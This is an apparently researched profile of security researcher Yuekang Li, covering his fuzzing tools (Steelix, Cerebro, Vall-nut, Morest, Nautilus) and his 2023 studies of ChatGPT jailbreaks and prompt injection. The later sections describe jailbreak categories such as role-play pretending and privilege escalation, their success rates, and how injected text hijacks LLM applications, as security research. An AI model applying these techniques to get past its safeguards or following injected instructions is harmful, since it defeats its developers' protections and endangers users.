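# Yuekang Li: from software testing at NTU to AI security research at UNSW Sydney

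## Training at NTU and the doctoral work on fuzzing, 2012 to 2020

Yuekang Li is a software-security researcher at UNSW Sydney, where he became a lecturer in August 2023 and holds a DECRA, an Australian Research Council award for early-career researchers. He trained at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore as a specialist in fuzzing, a way of testing a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. In 2023 he co-wrote some of the earliest systematic studies of how users get chatbots to produce forbidden content, and much of his research since then applies software-testing methods to AI systems.

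In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues describe fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed in syntax or meaning. Many fuzzers, the tools that do this, start from a few sample files and alter them at random. A blackbox fuzzer has no access to the program's internals. It is fast but reaches little of the code. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the program in depth, often by solving for inputs that would lead down a given path, and is slow on large programs. A greybox fuzzer gathers limited information as the program runs, mainly which code each input reached, and uses it to choose the next inputs. Coverage is the share of the code that a set of inputs has executed. When an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed, an input to alter further. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the most widely used greybox fuzzer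 at the time of Li's doctorate, works this way. Nearly all of his doctoral work extends AFL, competes with it or tries to defeat it.

The later work also uses two terms for attacks on large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained to predict text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection targets an application built on a model. The attacker supplies text, perhaps hidden in a web page that the application summarises, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. Finding either kind of attack means searching a vast space of inputs for the few that make a system misbehave. A fuzzer does the same kind of search, but it looks for crashes, which are much easier to recognise than bad answers.

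### Yang Liu's group

Li dates his bachelor's studies at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) from August 2012 to December 2015 and his doctorate from January 2016 to July 2020, both in the School of Computer Science and Engineering. His supervisor was Yang Liu, a professor there who runs a large group with broad interests. On his NTU *About Me* page, Liu lists model checking (proving by exhaustive search that a system cannot reach a bad state), malware detection, formal verification of security systems from hardware up to protocols, and finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs by combining machine learning with program analysis.

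From 2018 the group also published on testing neural networks. One of its tools, DeepHunter, applied coverage-guided fuzzing to them, and a testing conference accepted the paper on it in May 2019. So people around Li were fuzzing AI models four years before he turned to chatbots, though his own doctoral work was on ordinary software. Members of the group worked on fuzzing together. One chapter of his groupmate Hongxu Chen's thesis, Chen (2019), comes from a paper on Hawkeye, a fuzzer that steers towards chosen places in a program. Li is the third of that paper's seven authors.

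Li's thesis, *Semantic-based vulnerability analysis of software* (Li, 2020), is dated 2019, and NTU's repository received it on 9 July 2020. Li aims to improve greybox fuzzing for people who use it to repair software and to hinder it for people who use it to attack. Three parts of the thesis address the first aim, and one addresses the second.

The first part describes the Fuzzing Orchestration Toolkit (FOT), which is more a framework for trying out ideas than a new method. Anyone who wanted to try an idea in AFL had to modify a program whose parts were tightly coupled. FOT rebuilds the same design in the programming language Rust as separate connected modules, so a researcher can replace one without changing the rest. According to the project's page, *What is FOT?*, AFL and a similar tool, honggfuzz, are designed to need essentially no configuration, while FOT is designed primarily for combining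 techniques. Hongxu Chen led the published version, *FOT*, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented at a software-engineering conference in Florida. Li credits FOT and its extensions with finding dozens of previously unknown bugs in widely used open-source projects. FOT was probably more useful to him in the long run as the base for Cerebro, the third part of the thesis.

### Steelix and the four-byte word

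The second part came first, in *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which starts from a toy program that reads four characters and crashes if they spell MAZE. AFL randomly alters the input XXXX and at some point produces MXXX, which has one correct letter. But the program compares the whole word at once, so MXXX takes the same route through the code as XXXX did, and AFL discards it. AFL therefore has to get all four bytes right at the same time, which takes up to 2^32 tries (about 4.3 billion) because each byte has 256 possible values.

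If the programmer had instead written four nested tests, one for each letter, a correct M would reach new code. AFL would then keep MXXX, go on to MAXX, and reach MAZE after at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. The two programs have the same logic, and Steelix is designed to solve the first in about as few tries as the second, using the compiled file without the source code.

It detects partial matches in three steps:

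1. Before fuzzing starts, Steelix disassembles the program and lists the instructions and library calls that compare values of more than one byte. It skips single-byte comparisons, which AFL solves easily. It also skips comparisons of values that functions return. A hash, for instance, depends on every byte of the input, so a partly correct hash gives no hint about which byte to change.
2. It inserts extra code at each comparison that remains. As the program runs, this code reads the two values under comparison and counts how many consecutive bytes agree, from the front or from the back. Four bytes can be right or wrong in 16 patterns, and the count reduces these to five levels of progress, from no match to a full one. The saving matters because AFL's shared record of feedback is only 64 kilobytes in size.
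3. The fuzzer treats a higher count as it treats new coverage. It keeps the input, and it stores the position of the byte it has just changed.

The stored position also helps Steelix find the four crucial bytes, which may be anywhere in a file of thousands. Steelix assumes they are adjacent. Suppose the M at position 2 is already correct. The fuzzer tries all 256 values at position 1, makes no progress, then moves to position 3 and finds the A. From then on it works only in that direction, through Z to E. If the bytes are scattered across the file, this method fails and Steelix goes back to random changes.

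The main test used LAVA-M, a set of four small Linux utilities in which other researchers had planted 2,265 bugs. Each tool ran for five hours. The competing tools were VUzzer, which tracks how input bytes flow through the program, and AFL-lafintel, which rewrites source code to split long comparisons into nested single-byte ones.

| Program | Planted bugs | VUzzer | AFL-lafintel | Steelix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
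| base64 | 44 | 17 | 28 | 43 |
| md5sum | 57 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| uniq | 28 | 27 | 24 | 7 |
| who | 2,136 | 50 | 2 | 194 |
| Total | 2,265 | 95 | 54 | 272 |

The version of AFL built most like Steelix found no bugs, which is good evidence that Steelix's results came from its use of partial matches. The comparison with VUzzer is weaker because Li and colleagues took VUzzer's figures from its paper, as the tool had not yet been released. The totals also depend heavily on one program, `who`, which accounted for 194 of the 272 bugs.

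Steelix did much worse than VUzzer and AFL-lafintel on uniq. The test input there is a text file of ordinary strings, and changing it a byte at a time is too fine-grained. VUzzer swaps whole chunks of text between inputs, so it covers the code sooner. Steelix was also slower than AFL-lafintel, because code inserted into a finished binary runs more slowly than code that a compiler builds in. In five hours, AFL-lafintel completed 32.6 million runs and Steelix completed 4.5 million.

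The gains were more modest on real programs. In three of five programs, Steelix covered an average of 12.7% more lines of code than the comparable AFL. It also found nine new bugs and one CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). The comparable AFL missed three of these.

Within months, the value of the LAVA-M score came into doubt. In March 2018 the blogger moyix, one of LAVA's makers, argued in *Of Bugs and Baselines* that the set was too easy. Each planted bug is triggered by a particular four-byte value, and those values often appear directly in the compiled program. A short script could extract them and give them to ordinary AFL as a dictionary of values to try. With one hour per program, this found nearly all the bugs in three of the four utilities, and moyix judged that none of the published tools did better except a new fuzzer called Angora. In the fourth utility,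 *who*, simple methods found 1,731 of the 2,136 bugs after 24 hours and a few more tricks. These figures are not exactly comparable with Steelix's, because moyix ran each configuration only once and gave *who* far longer than five hours, but the gap between 1,731 and 194 is hard to attribute to luck.

The criticism applies to every fuzzer advertised with a LAVA-M score, but especially to Steelix, because a four-byte comparison is almost exactly the case it was designed for. The test showed that the mechanism worked, but gave little evidence of how often real bugs are guarded by such a comparison.

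Steelix had posed a good problem, but after about two years a later fuzzer overtook its mechanism as well. In 2019 Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues pointed out in *REDQUEEN* that input bytes often turn up unchanged in comparisons. Their tool runs the program once, reads both sides of each comparison, looks for one side in the input and pastes the other side over it, so it doesn't have to guess byte by byte. In five hours REDQUEEN found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs, both in `who`. It also found 337 that LAVA's makers had planted but not listed because they thought them unreachable. Aschermann and colleagues also singled out slowness as Steelix's weakness. Steelix had needed about ten minutes to find a crash in a small program from a hacking contest, which AFL could hardly find in three hours. REDQUEEN found it in less than 30 seconds.

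### Cerebro and the value of a seed

Steelix changes how a fuzzer alters an input. The third part of the thesis is about choosing which inputs to alter and how long to spend on each. A fuzzer working on a large program soon holds thousands of these inputs, called seeds, and time spent on a poor one is wasted. *Cerebro*, by Li, Xue and colleagues in 2019, treats the choice of the next seed and the number of new inputs to make from it as separate decisions. Fuzzing researchers call that number the seed's energy.

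Cerebro orders seeds by five properties. It favours small files, short running times, wide coverage, new coverage and paths through complicated code, where mistakes are more likely. Earlier fuzzers added such properties together using weights that people had chosen from experience. Cerebro uses no weights and instead first takes the seeds that no other seed beats on all five properties (the Pareto frontier), then the next layer, and so on.

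The new idea concerns energy. Existing fuzzers judged a seed by the code it had already reached. Li and his co-authors added what they named input potential, which measures the complexity of the code that lies close to the seed's path and that no input has reached yet. Each function in the program gets a complexity score. As long as a function remains unreached, it lends a bonus to the functions that lead to it, and the bonus halves with every step of distance:

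bonus = complexity score ÷ 2^distance, rounded down

If an unreached function has a score of 9, the function that calls it directly receives a bonus of 4 (9 ÷ 2, rounded down), the one before that 2, and the one before that 1. These bonuses disappear once an input reaches the function. In the paper's worked example, a seed starts with 17 points, 9 for the code on its own path and 8 for nearby code. After two more inputs explore most of the nearby code, the seed's total drops to 10. Cerebro sets a seed's energy in proportion to this total divided by the average over all seeds, so a seed gets less computing time as other inputs cover the code around it, even though the seed itself hasn't changed.

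Li and colleagues compared Cerebro with AFL and AFLFast, a variant of AFL that favours rarely used paths. They used eight programs, counting an old and a new version of the tool nm separately, and repeated each experiment ten times, usually for 24 hours, a more careful design than the one for Steelix. Cerebro found 14 previously unknown bugs, seven in a small JavaScript engine and seven in an Intel disassembler, and one CVE in radare2, a reverse-engineering tool. The developers confirmed and fixed all of them. On the bugs the fuzzers found often enough to compare, Cerebro was on average 2.9 times as fast as AFL and 4.7 times as fast as AFLFast.

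In the radare2 case, a rare branch in the faulty function leads away from the bug. AFLFast focused on that branch and found the bug in five of ten runs, while Cerebro and AFL found it in all ten. Cerebro usually found it sooner than AFL, because the unreached function beyond the bug kept raising the scores of seeds that came close.

The thesis instead summarises the results as around 50% more crashes than other leading fuzzers. That figure is weaker evidence than the number of bugs found and the time taken to find them, because one bug can cause many crashes. On the Intel disassembler, Cerebro recorded an average of 3,019 distinct crashes per run, which came from seven bugs, excluding failed internal checks. Aschermann and colleagues refused to report distinct crashes, arguing that different tools inflate the figure in different ways. The bug counts and times also favour Cerebro, though 14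 of the bugs came from two programs.

### Vall-nut, a defence against fuzzing

After three parts on better fuzzing, the thesis ends with a way to make fuzzing fail, because attackers use the same tools. A better fuzzer helps a company find holes before release, but it also helps a criminal who has bought the finished product. In *VALL-NUT*, the version that appeared as a paper in 2021, Li, Meng and colleagues proposed that the company test an ordinary copy of its program and ship a hardened one. They argued that companies can't rely on fuzzing their own software more thoroughly, because time before release is short and no theory establishes how much fuzzing is enough.

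The hardening relies on a difference between users and fuzzers. Users mostly supply valid files and fuzzers mostly supply broken ones, so code that handles errors runs constantly under a fuzzer and seldom otherwise. Vall-nut finds the steps in the program that at least 95% of random inputs take and no valid sample takes, and plants obstacle code there. This code jumps at random among 10,000 labelled spots, and it works against the three parts of a greybox fuzzer that Li's earlier tools had tried to improve:

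- The part that picks seeds drowns. Nearly every broken input seems to reach new code, so the fuzzer keeps it, and the queue fills with junk.
- The part that alters seeds loses its aim. Longer inputs unlock more of the fake code, so the fuzzer drifts towards bulky files in which a random change rarely touches anything important.
- The record of coverage stops being reliable. The fake code saturates it, and the same input takes a different path on each run.

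In 24-hour trials on six programs, Vall-nut cut the crashes that greybox fuzzers found by 76% on average, and their coverage by 34%. The paper also reports cuts in crashes of 87% for AFL and 74% for a second fuzzer, FairFuzz. Their plain mean is 80.5%, so the 76% must be a different kind of average. On three of the programs, AFL did worse than a blackbox version of itself, which was the goal. A stronger defence would gain little, since an attacker could switch to blackbox fuzzing. Vall-nut did not measurably slow the programs in ordinary use.

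The obstacle code adds about 1.2 megabytes, which is trivial for a large application but makes the smallest program in the test, at 156 kilobytes, almost nine times as big. The push towards bulky files stops at 8,000 bytes, so it did almost nothing on a video tool where the attacker's starting files averaged about 17,000 bytes, and the defence relied on its other two effects. The comparison with a rival defence, AntiFuzz, is also not quite even, because Li and colleagues switched off AntiFuzz's deliberate delays, which they considered unfair.

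The larger doubt is whether Vall-nut works against attackers who notice it. It hides bugs from one family of tools without removing them, and only while the attacker lacks the source code and has not found and cut out the obstacle code. Li and his co-authors argued that a simple count of frequently used paths would not expose the obstacle code, and FairFuzz, which concentrates on rare paths, failed to get around it. They did not test Vall-nut against a person examining the program by hand with a disassembler. For that case they suggested disguising the code further, and they conceded that attackers and defenders were in an endless arms race.

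## Research posts at NTU and the first work with Yi Liu and Gelei Deng, 2020 to 2023

According to Li, he became a research fellow in NTU's School of Computer Science and Engineering in June 2020, a month before his doctorate formally ended. In January 2021 he moved to the Continental-NTU Corporate Lab as a research assistant professor, and stayed until he left for Sydney in August 2023.

### Fuzzing for a car-parts company

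The lab was a partnership between the university and Continental, a German car parts maker. Its first phase ran from December 2019 to May 2025, according to MarkLines' *NTU Singapore, AUMOVIO launch Phase 2 lab focused on AI-defined mobility* (2026), and it is now named after AUMOVIO, the company Continental spun off from its automotive business. Much of its research concerned delivery robots, sensors and radio links. The company wanted the lab's software researchers to develop, among other things, ways to find faults in car software. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the lab has passed fuzzing tools to the company's business units and that one carmaker has used its fuzzing techniques on vehicle software. EDB does not name the tools, so they may not be Li's.

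AUMOVIO-NTU Corporate Lab's *Achievements and Awards* lists several papers by Li. The earliest, *Ori* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), presents a greybox fuzzer for SOME/IP, a lightweight protocol that devices in a car use to call functions on one another and announce events. The paper predates Li's post at the lab, so he was probably already working on the lab's problems as a research fellow.

AFL, the fuzzer behind most of his doctoral work, normally starts a program, hands it a file and waits for it to finish. A SOME/IP server keeps running and waits for messages, and it rejects most randomly altered ones at once. Ori has an "attach" mode that tests servers efficiently. It also preserves the structure of the messages it alters, so they remain valid and reach deeper code. Engineers from Autocrypt, a vehicle-security company, later listed Ori among the references for *Automotive Ethernet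 Fuzzing*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

In a talk at an automotive event, *Bridging the Gaps of Grey-box Fuzzing*, Li and Sheikh Mahbub Habib of Continental described what industry work had taught them (Li and Habib, 2022). Researchers had concentrated on choosing inputs and interpreting feedback, as Li had in his doctorate, and had underestimated how hard it can be to run the program. A library cannot run by itself, so someone has to write a small program, called a fuzz driver, that calls its functions. Software for a router or another small device may not run on an ordinary computer. Li and Habib presented prototypes that generate fuzz drivers automatically and emulate such devices. These prototypes had found dozens of vulnerabilities in open-source libraries and routers.

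Li and Habib also co-wrote, with seven others, a 2023 paper on monitoring the security of car software using a "trustworthiness score". This problem concerns suppliers more than fuzzing researchers, because a supplier needs to know the overall condition of its software as well as its individual bugs.

Li also continued to work on general-purpose fuzzing. The computer-science bibliography dblp credits HasteFuzz to him and Zhengjie Du. HasteFuzz is a version of AFL's successor AFL++ that filters out inputs likely to duplicate earlier ones. They entered it in a competition at the 2023 Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) workshop in Melbourne. The organisers' paper, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Liu, Metzman and colleagues, 2023), reports that eight entries and four established fuzzers ran for 23 hours at a time, with 20 repetitions, on 53 benchmarks from real open-source projects. Of these,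 38 measured coverage and 15 contained one known bug each.

HasteFuzz won first place for coverage and 11,337 US dollars from Google, mainly because it was consistent. It ranked first on 16 of the coverage benchmarks and in the top three on 35. libAFL_libFuzzer ranked first on 23 but reached almost no code on three others. Google (2023) gave the bug-finding prize to two other fuzzers, which each found 8 of the 15 bugs. HasteFuzz found 6, the same number as unmodified AFL++, so its greater coverage did not lead to more bugs.

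### Morest and the order of calls

By May 2022 Li was publishing with Yi Liu and Gelei Deng, with whom he would study chatbots a year later. Both were at NTU, apparently as doctoral students. Yi Liu, who is not Li's former supervisor Yang Liu, had written papers on optimising JavaScript and on analysing the small programs that run inside WeChat. Deng worked on penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yi Liu led the first of their joint papers on web services and Deng led the second. Li was the corresponding author of both, and Yang Liu was a co-author.

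Many web services have a RESTful API, a set of operations that other programs call over the web to create, read, update or delete data. The calls have to come in the right order. In Petstore, a demonstration service for a pet shop, nobody can order a pet until someone has created a record of it and marked the pet as available. A testing tool that ignores this gets error messages and never reaches the code that handles orders.

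Earlier tools had tackled the problem from opposite ends. RESTler tries single calls and extends the sequences that work, which is slow because it has no overall picture of the service. RestTestGen plans whole sequences from the service's OpenAPI specification, a file that describes each operation with its inputs and responses. Those files often contain mistakes, and RestTestGen cannot correct them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Morest*, combined the two approaches. Their tool starts with a plan and corrects it as it goes:

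1. It turns the specification into a graph. Every operation is a node, and so is every kind of data object, such as Pet or Order. Arrows run from an operation to the objects it returns, and from an object to the operations that need it or one of its properties. Other links join two kinds of object that have a property in common, and operations that share a web address.
2. It generates sequences. For each kind of object, Morest pairs every operation that returns it with every operation that uses it. It then moves on to linked objects and joins two sequences if one ends with the call that begins the other. "Place order, get pet" and "get pet, find pets by status" make a sequence of three calls. Morest discards any sequence that uses an object before creating it or after deleting it.
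3. It sends the calls one at a time, because a later call may need a value from an earlier response. For other inputs it favours values that worked before or that fall within the documented range, and otherwise it picks at random.
4. It compares the responses with the graph, adds missing links and removes wrong ones. Then it generates new sequences.

In the fourth step, Morest infers links between fields that the specification leaves out. Petstore's specification, for example, never states that the `petId` in an order is the `id` of a pet. Suppose Morest retrieves an order with `id` 1 and `petId` 1, and then a pet with `id` 1. Either field in the order could refer to the pet. The next order has `id` 2 and `petId` 4, and its pet has `id` 4, so only `petId` matches. Morest links the two fields and can now use the `petId` from an order to look up a pet. If an operation keeps failing on inputs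 that came through a link, Morest removes the link but can restore it later.

Liu and colleagues compared Morest with RESTler, RestTestGen and EvoMaster. EvoMaster can examine a program's internals, but in this comparison it ran without doing so. They ran each tool five times on each of six services, for eight hours per run. The services ranged from about 1,000 to 315,000 lines of code. They counted server errors as failures and sorted these by hand into distinct bugs. The table gives the average number of bugs per run.

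| Service | Morest | RESTler | RestTestGen | EvoMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petstore | 9.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| SpreeCommerce | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bitbucket | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LanguageTool | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| FeatureService | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Magento | 14.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 43.6 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 13.8 |

Morest made successful calls to 91 of the 157 operations on average, against 36 for RESTler, the next best. This is probably the clearest evidence for the method, since the graph is meant to help calls succeed. The reported 26% gain in code coverage over RESTler is harder to interpret because it appears to come from adding up the lines covered in all six services, and about four-fifths of those lines are in Magento, the online-shop software. On Bitbucket alone, Morest covered more than twice as many lines as RESTler.

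The tools tied on LanguageTool, a grammar checker. Its specification requires a username and a key for some operations, but the server fails when it receives both. Morest can repair links between operations, but it could not fix this kind of mistake.

Morest found 44 bugs, 13 of which the other tools missed. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed only two of the 44, both in Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service. UNSW's *CSE welcomes Dr Yuekang Li* credits Li with helping to find hundreds of bugs, including some in Bitbucket, but doesn't name the tool, which was almost certainly Morest. In the case that Liu and colleagues describe, Morest created a project, created a repository inside it and then requested the repository's history with a meaningless file path, and the server failed. Atlassian's developers fixed both bugs.

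### From bugs to attacks with Nautilus

Morest detects bugs by the server's error code, but a successful attack may not produce one. For example, BuddyPress, an add-on for the blogging system WordPress, once had a flaw that let an ordinary member become an administrator. The attacker creates a group, requests the page for managing its members, copies an identity token from the reply and uses it to change their own role. The attack takes six calls, including signing up, logging in and checking the result, and none triggers a server error.

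Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a tool for such cases, *Nautilus*. They first reviewed 609 published vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs and found that 499 (82%) took more than one call to exploit. Nautilus adds notes to the API specification about which operations must come first, which differently named inputs mean the same thing, and where to get values that work. People can also add notes, which took Deng's testers about a minute per web address.

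The tool explores the service until 30 minutes pass without a new success. Then it replaces some of the inputs in the sequences that worked with attack text from a dictionary and checks whether the attack succeeded. Signs of success are a changed status code, data that the specification doesn't describe, or a reply showing that the server executed the text, such as "2" in response to "1+1". Nautilus covers only flaws in how a service handles user input, about half of the 609.

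Nautilus found 26 vulnerabilities in six web applications, three of them made deliberately insecure for teaching. The best rival, a widely used scanner called ZAP, found 14, and Morest found 12, although all the tools had the same attack dictionary. In a separate test, Nautilus found 35 of 50 known vulnerabilities. The paper gives its false alarm rate as 24.74%, which is the average of six separate rates. The pooled counts give 13 false alarms in 40 reports, or about a third. This assumes that the labels on the two columns in the paper's table are swapped, because the counts don't produce the published average otherwise.

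Deng and colleagues also ran Nautilus on nine services in real use and found 23 new vulnerabilities. Three were in Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, and one, in Atlassian's Confluence, let an attacker run code on the server. People had added notes to the specification by hand for these four, so the most impressive finds were not fully automatic. The paper gives conflicting counts of the vulnerabilities that vendors have confirmed (23 and 21) and of those with a CVE entry (12 and 10).

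### Neural networks and stuttered speech

Li's work on testing AI systems goes back at least to 2019. UNSW's publication list includes *DiffChaser*, a conference paper from that year on detecting disagreements between deep neural networks, with Li as the fourth of six authors. Bad answers are harder to recognise than crashes, and looking for disagreements is one way to find them. If two networks that should agree give different answers, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing which answer is right.

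The same idea returns in *ASTER*, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) released in August 2023, about two months after the first work on prompt injection. Yi Liu was again the lead author, Deng was a co-author, and Li, already listed at UNSW, was the corresponding author. ASTER tests how well speech recognition works for people who stutter. Existing recordings of stuttered speech are too uniform to expose most failures, and they come without a transcript of what the speaker would have said fluently. ASTER therefore takes fluent recordings and adds the stutter itself, in five ways:

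- a silence of 50 to 200 milliseconds in the middle of a word;
- a syllable stretched to between two and four times its length;
- a repeated syllable;
- a repeated word;
- a filler such as "um", copied from elsewhere in the same recording so that the voice matches.

The check is an example of metamorphic testing, which tests whether a system's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. Here, the transcript should be the same with and without the stutter. ASTER flags a recording if the new transcript differs too much in meaning from the original text, and a person then decides whether the system failed. About 31% of the flagged cases were false alarms, including some recordings too garbled for people to understand.

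To limit the garbling, ASTER works like a fuzzer and keeps only promising recordings for further changes. It gives priority to recordings on which the speech systems disagree, because disagreement suggests that at least one system recognized the words, and to those that stay close to the original in meaning. ASTER balances the two criteria with a Pareto frontier, the method Li had used in Cerebro to rank seeds.

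Liu and colleagues started from 1,212 recordings in Mozilla's public Common Voice collection and made 50 stuttered variants of each. Four open-source models had word error rates of 23% to 27% on these variants. The commercial services of Microsoft, Google and IBM did better, at 12% to 16%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the open-source figures are error rates or increases over fluent speech. The difference may be small, because five models had transcribed each of the original recordings identically.

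These numbers matter only if the artificial stutter resembles a real one. Liu and colleagues collected 100 survey responses, each covering ten pairs of clips, and asked listeners to identify the real stutter in each pair. The listeners' choices showed almost no agreement, and a statistical test found no significant difference between real and generated clips (p = 0.768). The researchers treat this as strong evidence that the two are indistinguishable. They also describe the test as rejecting the hypothesis of no difference, but a p-value that high means the test failed to reject it. The listeners were fluent English speakers from the researchers' university who had received some training on stuttering, and people who stutter or speech therapists might have identified the real clips more often.

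## The first studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while Li, Yi Liu and Deng were working on web services. On 23 May 2023 they and seven others posted *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a study of how users get past the chatbot's restrictions. A study of prompt injection followed in June. Li was still at NTU's corporate lab then, but both papers now list UNSW as his employer because the group revised them after he moved.

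The group approached chatbots much as it had approached web services with Nautilus. They collected jailbreaks that other people had written, sorted them into a taxonomy and ran each one several times, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. They later tested commercial applications and reported the weaknesses to the vendors. They also suggested that researchers treat jailbreak prompts as a kind of malware and generate new ones by altering old ones, which is roughly what a fuzzer does with its seeds. MasterKey, a study of automated jailbreaking, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2024. UNSW lists Li as its third author, after Deng and Yi Liu.

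### 78 prompts and 31,200 queries

Yi Liu led the jailbreak study, and Li was fourth of its ten authors. All 78 prompts came from one website, Jailbreak Chat. Each is a template with a gap for a question, so the same prompt can carry any request. Three of the authors sorted the prompts separately, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, then compared their results, revised the categories and sorted again. They ended with ten patterns in three types:

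- Pretending (three patterns) places the question in an invented situation, such as a role play. It appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts.
- Attention shifting (four patterns) presents the question as a different kind of task, such as translation. Five prompts used it.
- Privilege escalation (three patterns) tries to persuade the model that its restrictions no longer apply. Fourteen prompts used it.

The counts add up to more than 78 because some prompts combine types.

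For the questions, the group took eight prohibited scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and wrote five questions for each, 40 in all. They put every question into every prompt and sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT:

40 questions × 78 prompts × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 queries

The queries cost 402.21 US dollars. Judging the responses probably took the most work, because the researchers checked by hand whether each one broke the policy. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave a prohibited answer. The last column shows the results when the group asked GPT-4 the same questions without a jailbreak, 25 times per scenario.

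| Scenario | GPT-3.5, jailbreak | GPT-4, jailbreak | GPT-4, no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fraud or deception | 87.7% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Violating privacy | 86.4% | 70.1% | 4% |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% | 20% |
| Unqualified legal, financial or medical advice | 79.3% | 65.9% | 4% |
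| Harmful content | 73.4% | 45.2% | 4% |
| All | 87.2% | 74.6% | 29% |

GPT-4 was better protected than GPT-3.5 in every category where OpenAI restricted the model at all. (The paper's text at one point gives 87.20% as GPT-4's rate, but the tables show that this is GPT-3.5's rate.) ChatGPT never refused in the first two scenarios, with or without a jailbreak, and the questions there were mild, such as how best to target young voters. Leaving out those two scenarios gives a fairer measure of what the jailbreaks achieved. The rates then fall to 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4, and GPT-4's rate without a jailbreak falls from 29% to about 5%.

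Liu and colleagues also compared the strength of each restriction with the penalties in US law and found that they often did not match. Fraud, for which they listed up to 30 years in prison, was the easiest of the six restricted categories to jailbreak. Harmful content was the hardest, although they listed only civil penalties for it. They called for OpenAI to align its content policy more closely with law and ethical standards, update it regularly and consult experts. They acknowledged that they were not legal experts, and the legal comparison is the weakest part of the paper. It matches each category with a single example statute, and the one for harmful content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users post.

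### How well the jailbreak figures have held up

The high success rates partly reflect where the prompts came from. Liu and colleagues describe the 78 prompts as verified jailbreaks, so they measured the success of known attacks rather than how often a typical attempt would succeed. They took the prompts from one website, but say that other prompts online were similar to some extent. The rates for individual patterns, which range from 69.0% to 93.5%, are less reliable because the lowest and highest each come from a pattern with only two prompts.

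The judging is harder to assess. Three of the authors worked separately to reduce the effect of personal opinion, but the paper does not report how often they agreed. A later version of the study, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues), clarifies that the judges asked only whether ChatGPT had given a coherent answer, not whether the answer was accurate or would work. An answer counted as a success may therefore have been useless to a criminal. At UNSW, Li returned to the problem of judging jailbreaks.

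The group presented that version at a workshop in Brazil in July 2024, by which time the original had 171 citations. They had added more model versions, which doubled the number of queries to 62,400. The same 78 prompts now succeeded in 53.08% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 30.20% on GPT-4, and success fell significantly between earlier and later versions of the models.

This may be weak evidence about new attacks, because the prompts had been public for months and OpenAI could block them individually. Something similar had already happened to a family of prompts called "Do Anything Now". In the 2023 study, an older version succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and the newest in all 200. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to OpenAI having started to ban the older versions.

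OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the 2023 rates don't describe its current ones. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described the position at the end of 2025, using tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Every leading model could still be broken, but the time needed to break some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Liu and colleagues had guessed that GPT-4 resisted better because it understood its own output better. Davies's results count against this as a general explanation, because a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credited the improvement to engineering effort.

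By 2026, some developers' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under 300 dollars, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated 14,000 dollars. Those two models are not immune, though. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

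The 2023 design did not test whether a model still answered harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Newer tests also correct this omission. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures both whether refusals hold under common attacks and whether the model still answers harmless questions.

### Prompt injection in 36 applications

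A company that builds a writing assistant on an LLM usually writes fixed instructions, adds whatever the user types and sends both to the model as one text. Prompt injection exploits this mixture. Yi Liu also led the June study, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), with Li as third author. It compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program mistakes user data for part of a command. Nautilus had searched web services for flaws of this general kind. The comparison is useful but makes the problem look easier than it is, because a language model receives together the commands and data that a database program can keep apart.

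The group first tried existing techniques on ten commercial applications, two each from five categories, such as chatbots and code assistants. The techniques partly worked on two of them. Most of the attacks were stopped by features that were not deliberate defences. Many applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, so they did not act on instructions inside it. Others required a strict format, or took so many steps that they timed out before showing a result.

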